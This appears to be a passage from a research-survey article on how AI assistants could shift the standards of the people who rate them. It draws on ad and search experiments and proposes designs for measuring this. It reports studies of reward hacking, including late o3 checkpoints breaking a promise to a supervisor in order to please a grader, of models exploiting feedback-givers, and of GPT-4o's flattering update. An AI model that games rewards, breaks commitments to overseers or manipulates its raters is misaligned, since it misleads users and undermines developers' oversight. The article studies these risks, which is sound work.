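To check the method, the researchers trained three models, one to please the grader, one the user and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the gap correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same researchers, adds a test on two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward. The one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had a gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The other, based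 on Kimi K2.5, had learned the cheating less thoroughly, and its gap changed much less.

The main experiment used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run for capability, with no safety training. Across 14 programming evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more often on average, while their preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. In another evaluation, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then could not finish its task without it. An early version broke the promise 40 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks, and 24 percent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

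This is strong evidence about one model in programming tasks. In the blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reward-seeking may therefore depend on how a developer trains a model.

A principle from Redwood Research helps explain when training would lead a model to exploit influence over its raters. A pattern of thinking becomes more common to the extent that it causes behaviour that gets the pattern selected, and its final frequency also depends on how likely it was at the start. *Physics of RL* applies similar reasoning in a simplified mathematical model and proposes that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, even if it starts out very rare.

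An invented example shows why the diversity of training environments could matter. Suppose each environment multiplies the frequency of a trick that works only there by 100, and doubles the frequency of a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. The habit starts ten thousand times rarer than any of the tricks. After training in a single environment, the trick is still far more common than the habit. After 20 environments, the habit has grown about a millionfold and is slightly more common than each trick. If it had started a thousand times rarer still, ten more environments would have made up the difference. The calculation assumes that what a model learns in one environment carries over fully to the others, which may not happen in real training.

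Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework could in principle cover a tendency to shift evaluators, if researchers could measure how often a model displays it.

A reward-seeking model does not necessarily have performative power, and without any it could still find answers that fool its evaluators. If it had a great deal of power, it might also work out that changing its evaluators would increase its reward, even if training had not already selected for that strategy. Nobody has tested whether the late o3 version would treat human raters this way.

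### What simulated raters leave unproved

Williams and colleagues showed that a model trained on feedback can learn to exploit a weakness in whoever gives the feedback. They acknowledge that parts of their settings are unrealistic but argue that the results matter as long as a small fraction of real users give feedback that can be exploited this way. Their experiments cannot show how large that fraction is, or whether real conversations contain cues as clear as those in the profiles.

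Real feedback would also be harder to learn from. The simulated users rated every reply, and each rating was an average over all the scores the user might have given, which removed much of the noise. In three of the four settings, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was both the simulated user and the model being trained, so some of what it learned may exploit quirks of Llama that people don't share.

The largest gap is that no experiment described here combines a language model, real raters and a reward for changing those raters. A simulated user who starts afresh in every conversation cannot develop new standards over a month. Most of the training covered only one or two replies per conversation, and training with up to ten was too unstable to produce significantly more harm. The 2020 tests rewarded a lasting change in future conditions, but they used tiny programs and no people.

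Such an experiment could start with one model and train it in two ways. In one version, the same evaluators would use and rate the model throughout. In the other, each round would have new evaluators, so that earlier influence could not affect later ratings. Afterwards, the researchers would randomly assign new groups of people to use one of the two final models for a month and then rate a set of anchor items.

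If the model trained with permanent evaluators shifted the new groups further, its training had probably rewarded influence. The researchers would need several training runs of each kind, since two models can differ by chance. They would also have to rule out that the permanent evaluators had become more skilled and taught the model something useful. Anchor items with known answers could help with this. If both models shifted people equally, the incentive to influence evaluators might still be present, because a few rounds of training may be too few to reveal it.

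## Field measurements on search platforms and what they imply for AI assistants

The field measurements of performative power come from search engines and use clicks as data. People click constantly, and an experimenter can swap the positions of two results without changing either one. Judgments of an AI assistant's answers are less frequent and don't allow a comparable swap, so only part of the method carries over.

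### Swapping two results

Hardt and colleagues found a way, which they call discrete display design, to turn existing research on display positions into a lower bound on $P$. In their setup, a platform scores items for each viewer and shows the two highest-scoring ones in two slots, with the top item in the more noticeable slot. The action set contains every scoring rule that changes no score by more than the largest gap between any viewer's top two scores. Changes of that size are enough to swap the top two items for every viewer at once, so the action set includes that swap.

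Let $Y_0(u)$ be 1 if viewer $u$ chooses the top item in its usual place and 0 otherwise, and let $Y_1(u)$ be the same for that item after the swap. The causal effect of position is

$$\beta = \Big|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{u}\mathbb{E}\big[Y_1(u) - Y_0(u)\big]\Big|$$

Since the swap is one of the available actions, $P \ge \beta$. The bound has some slack because $\beta$ includes the clicks the top item loses but not those the other item gains.

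The proof assumes that each person's choices depend on what the platform shows them, not on what it shows anyone else. Position studies change the display order for some viewers at a time, whereas the platform's action would change it for all of them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner expect the assumption to hold for search advertising over a short period, since people don't usually see each other's clicks.

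Hardt and colleagues applied the design to *Position Effects in Search Advertising and their Moderators*, a 2015 study by Sridhar Narayanan and Kirthi Kalyanam. Google auctions its advertising slots, so ads in the first and second slots differ in more than position. Narayanan and Kalyanam therefore compared ads that narrowly won the first slot with ads that narrowly missed it. This required bidding records that competitors normally hide from each other. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the researchers had these records for four competing advertisers because one had bought the other three.

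The first slot brought an extra 0.0048 clicks each time an ad appeared. If each search counts as a separate viewer, $P$ is at least 0.0048. The average in the second slot was 0.02326 clicks, so the increase was

$$\frac{0.0048}{0.02326} \approx 21\%$$

That is 48 more clicks per ten thousand appearances, on top of about 233. The bound is small in absolute terms because most people ignore ads, but a fifth more visitors would matter to an advertiser. The estimate comes from four firms and close auctions, and the effect could differ where one ad is much better than the other.

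### An experiment in the participants' own browsers

*An engine not a camera* reports an experiment on Google Search and Bing. The researchers wrote a Chrome extension that rearranged results on participants' own computers, so they did not need cooperation from Google or Microsoft or access to their ranking algorithms.

Whenever a participant searched, the extension hid the page, picked one of seven arrangements at random and showed the page in that arrangement, usually within about 40 milliseconds. One arrangement was the original page. Three swapped two of the top three results. Of the other three, one hid the shopping box, one hid the box and the top ads, and one hid both and swapped the first two results. A repeated search got the same arrangement, so that participants would not see the order change. The extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms.

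The researchers recruited the 85 participants through personal contact or email. Between September 2023 and January 2024, the participants made 56,971 clicks, almost 99 percent of them on Google. The researchers analyzed 45,625 of these clicks. They excluded clicks from each participant's first four days, when awareness of the study might have influenced their behavior, and clicks on pages whose elements the extension could not identify reliably.

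| Change to the Google results page | Result affected | Share of its clicks lost |
|---|---|---|
| First result drops one place | First | 44% |
| First result drops two places | First | More than 50% |
| Second result drops one place | Second | 39% |
| Shopping box appears | First | 23% |
| Ads and shopping box appear | First | 44% |
| Shopping box appears, first result drops one place | First | 53% |
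| Ads and shopping box appear, first result drops one place | First | 66% |

Moving the first result down one place reduced its share of all clicks from 43 to 24 percent, and moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points. Google's performative power over clicks on the first result is therefore at least 0.27 among these participants.

The estimates in the last four rows are less certain because they cover only searches where Google normally shows a shopping box. Those searches produced 3.2 percent of the clicks, or roughly 1,500 across all seven arrangements. The effect on Bing seemed even larger than on Google, but that estimate is based on only about 600 searches.

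In every arrangement, the first result received the most clicks. A search engine that judged its ranking only by whether the top result got the most clicks would have counted all of these orders as correct. Relevance still mattered, because Google's original first result drew more clicks in the top position than the results that replaced it.

The researchers had a particular antitrust case in mind. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for favouring its own shopping comparison service. To estimate Google's power over a rival service, they suppose that 80 percent of its search referrals come from Google, and that it ranks in the top two for 70 percent of those. They take the 66 percent loss from the table and reduce it by a fifth, to allow for a smaller effect in second place:

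$$0.8 \times 0.7 \times (0.8 \times 0.66) \approx 30\%$$

Google could then redirect about 30 percent of the rival's search traffic.

### Effects that outlast the click

In the browser experiment, the researchers assumed that rearranging one search does not affect how a person behaves in later ones, so they could use each participant's searches in all seven arrangements. But power over evaluators consists of the lasting effects that this assumption rules out. If a developer chose between two models at random for every message, each user would experience both, and a comparison of the ratings would miss any change in that user's standards. To detect such a change, the developer has to assign each person to one model and keep them on it.

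Assistants also lack a clean equivalent of the swap. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) points out that each chatbot query and its context are effectively unique. Factual answers may get better ratings than empathetic ones just because people ask different questions when they want facts. Making an answer more factual can also change the effect of its other features, since empathy may become annoying alongside a list of facts.

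Ratings are also scarce. The participants in the browser experiment supplied more than 500 usable clicks each. Users of Meta's chatbot leave about one "Love" reaction per thousand messages, so collecting 45,625 reactions would take some 45 million messages. Users also choose whether to react, so a change in who responds can look like a change in standards.

Google's advertising team dealt with the problem of lasting effects when it set out to measure ads blindness, in which people who have seen poor ads become less willing to click on any ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe two methods. In one, some users get a new advertising system for months while others keep the old one, and then everyone gets the same system. Any difference in clicking in this final period must come from what the two groups saw earlier.

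The other method tracks the change as it happens. Each day, Google gives the new system to a fresh random sample of users who have otherwise had the old one, and compares their clicks with those of users who have had the new system throughout. Both groups see the same system that day, but only the second group is used to it.

For an assistant, this comparison would isolate the effect of the change in evaluators. On average, people who have used the new model $f$ for months rate its answers $S(f,f)$, and people who used the old model $\phi$ until today rate them $S(\phi,f)$. In the earlier example, where the average rating rose from 7.0 to 7.8, the daily sample would provide the missing figure, 7.5.

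However, people may notice a sudden change of model, and using a new model for months may change what they ask it. The operator should therefore also have both groups rate saved anchor items. It should invite everyone originally assigned to either group, including those who have stopped using the assistant, because the average rating can rise just because some people leave.

Hohnhold and colleagues usually needed about three months per study. Users' willingness to click approached a new level roughly exponentially. If evaluators' standards moved the same way, with a hypothetical time constant of 60 days, a two-week test would capture 21 percent of the eventual shift and a three-month test would capture 78 percent. Nobody knows the real time constant for assistants.

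Short tests can also get the direction of an effect wrong. They may suggest that more ads bring in more money, but on phones the long-term effects were strong enough that Google halved the number of ads over two years, which benefited the business. *Focus on the Long-Term*, the paper behind these methods, attributes the long-term effects to the quality of the ads people had already seen.

An operator could also exempt some users from all changes. Collis explains in *The consumer welfare effects of online ads* that Facebook measures the combined longer-term effect of the interventions it tests by keeping a group of users out of all of them. A developer that kept a small random group on one old model could measure how far a series of newer models had shifted everyone else. The users on the old model would miss real improvements, which makes this hard to justify for very long.

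### Users who talk to each other

Users discuss assistants at work and post the assistants' answers online, so the no-interference assumption is much less plausible than it is for clicks. Suppose using a new model shifts a person's anchor ratings by $a$, and hearing about it from others shifts everyone's ratings by $b$ times the share of people who use it. In a trial with 1 percent of users, the exposed group shifts by $a + 0.01b$ and the unexposed group by $0.01b$. The difference between the groups is $a$, but if the developer releases the model to everyone, ratings shift by $a + b$.

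With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.2$, the trial measures a shift of 0.3, but the release causes a shift of 0.5. If public criticism instead makes people stricter, so that $b = -0.4$, the release causes a shift of −0.1. The trial result then has the wrong sign and is not a lower bound on the release's effect. Lower bounds from small trials hold for a whole population only if people do not influence each other, or if their influence adds to the direct effect.

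One remedy is to assign whole workplaces or schools to a model, so that most conversations about it are between people in the same group. This requires more people, because colleagues' ratings tend to change together. With $m$ people per workplace and a correlation of $\rho$ between their changes, the required number of people grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. For workplaces of 50 and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45, so the earlier test with 875 people per group would need about 3,000 per group, or about 60 workplaces. Even then, news reports and social media would reach both groups.

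### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, is the best-documented case of user ratings misleading a developer. Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good. The company also gave the update to a small number of users, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers and use of the product were favourable too. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response.

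OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it saw that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news account of the episode, describes users' complaints and a test in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and ChatGPT supplied affirmations celebrating hunger.

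The episode shows that an update can get good user ratings and still behave in ways that its developer and many users reject. It does not show that the update changed anyone's standards, because the favourable ratings were for the new model's own answers. Most users also had the update for only about four days, which left little time for their standards to shift.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. This explanation is consistent with a change in users' standards, but equally consistent with people growing tired of flattery or bringing more personal problems to the model as they came to know it.

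Once the withdrawal had put everyone back on the old version, OpenAI could have found out by comparing the people who had tried the update before its release with those who had received it only for those few days. This is Google's first method, which ends with a period in which everyone has the same system. OpenAI mentions no such comparison in either of its accounts. The public criticism would have complicated it, since people in both groups may have become more alert to flattery.

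OpenAI also announced that it would weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily, which is a sensible response to answers that please people only briefly. But this also rewards a model for what its users come to like after weeks of using it, and that kind of selection revealed the incentive to influence in Krueger and colleagues' tests. A developer that trains on long-term satisfaction therefore needs anchor items more than one that trains on immediate reactions.

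### Longer experiments with assistants

Some recent experiments have followed people who used an assistant repeatedly in everyday settings. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 paid participants discuss relationship advice with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the AI had no information about the participant, one had access to earlier conversations, and one had information from a survey.

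For all three versions of the AI, ratings of competence and usefulness each rose by 0.14 points per session, or more than half a point from the first day to the fifth. Ratings of how appropriate its replies were did not change, so participants had not become more generous in all their ratings. But each day had a new topic, and every participant used an AI, so the increases may reflect the conversations or growing familiarity rather than a change in standards.

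The study's questions about social norms come closer to anchor items, because participants answered the same ones before and after the five days. By the end, they were more willing to accept that people share intimate information with chatbots, by 0.74 points on average. The study had no unexposed group to compare with this change, but random assignment allows a firmer comparison between versions of the AI. After adjustment for initial answers, people whose AI remembered them were 0.22 points less accepting of seeking advice from chatbots than people whose AI did not. Relative to the version without personal information, $P$ for this attitude is therefore at least about 0.22. Akbulut and colleagues treat the result as exploratory, and an attitude to chatbots differs from a standard for judging their answers.

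The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues also measured where people preferred to take personal problems. They preferred friends and family to the AI, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale with a flattering AI than with a neutral one. In a separate test, 54.6 percent of 500 people chose the flattering AI over a neutral and a challenging one. People who like flattery may also choose flattering assistants in ordinary use, and their ratings would then differ from other users' ratings even if no assistant had changed anybody.

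People can use a poor assistant repeatedly without becoming more careful. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), psychology students talked with assistants that had been helpful, unhelpful or a mixture of the two. When the students got no feedback on how their decisions had turned out, their confidence at the end moved 43 to 46 percentage points towards the assistant's position, whatever its record. In an earlier experiment with feedback, the assistant's persuasiveness did depend on its record. Users often never learn whether a deployed assistant's advice was right, so the assistant could stay influential despite many mistakes.

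### What outsiders can measure

On social media, outside researchers have already measured more than clicks. Scientific American reported on a study in *Science* that used a browser extension to move polarising posts up or down in people's X feeds, without the platform's approval, and found an effect on polarisation. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) is a practical guide to such experiments and comes with free software for running them.

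X also lets users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this setting to run an experiment without the company's cooperation. They randomly assigned active users in the United States to one feed or the other for seven weeks and measured their political attitudes. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed shifted people's opinions. Some participants had started with each kind of feed, so the researchers could separately study the effects of turning the algorithm on and turning it off. Studies of how an AI model influences its evaluators need to measure the effects of both introducing and withdrawing the model, since withdrawing it may not undo its influence.

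A similar experiment on assistants is feasible because ChatGPT lets users write standing instructions that change how it behaves. Researchers could randomly assign some participants an instruction that makes it more flattering, leave it unchanged for the rest, and have everyone rate the same anchor items after two or three months. OpenAI could make the flattering style the default for everyone, so the difference between the two groups' average ratings would be a lower bound on its power over these users, provided that they do not influence each other. But the researchers could not test unreleased models. They also would not know whose ratings OpenAI uses in training, so only the company could work out how much of its feedback comes from people like the participants.
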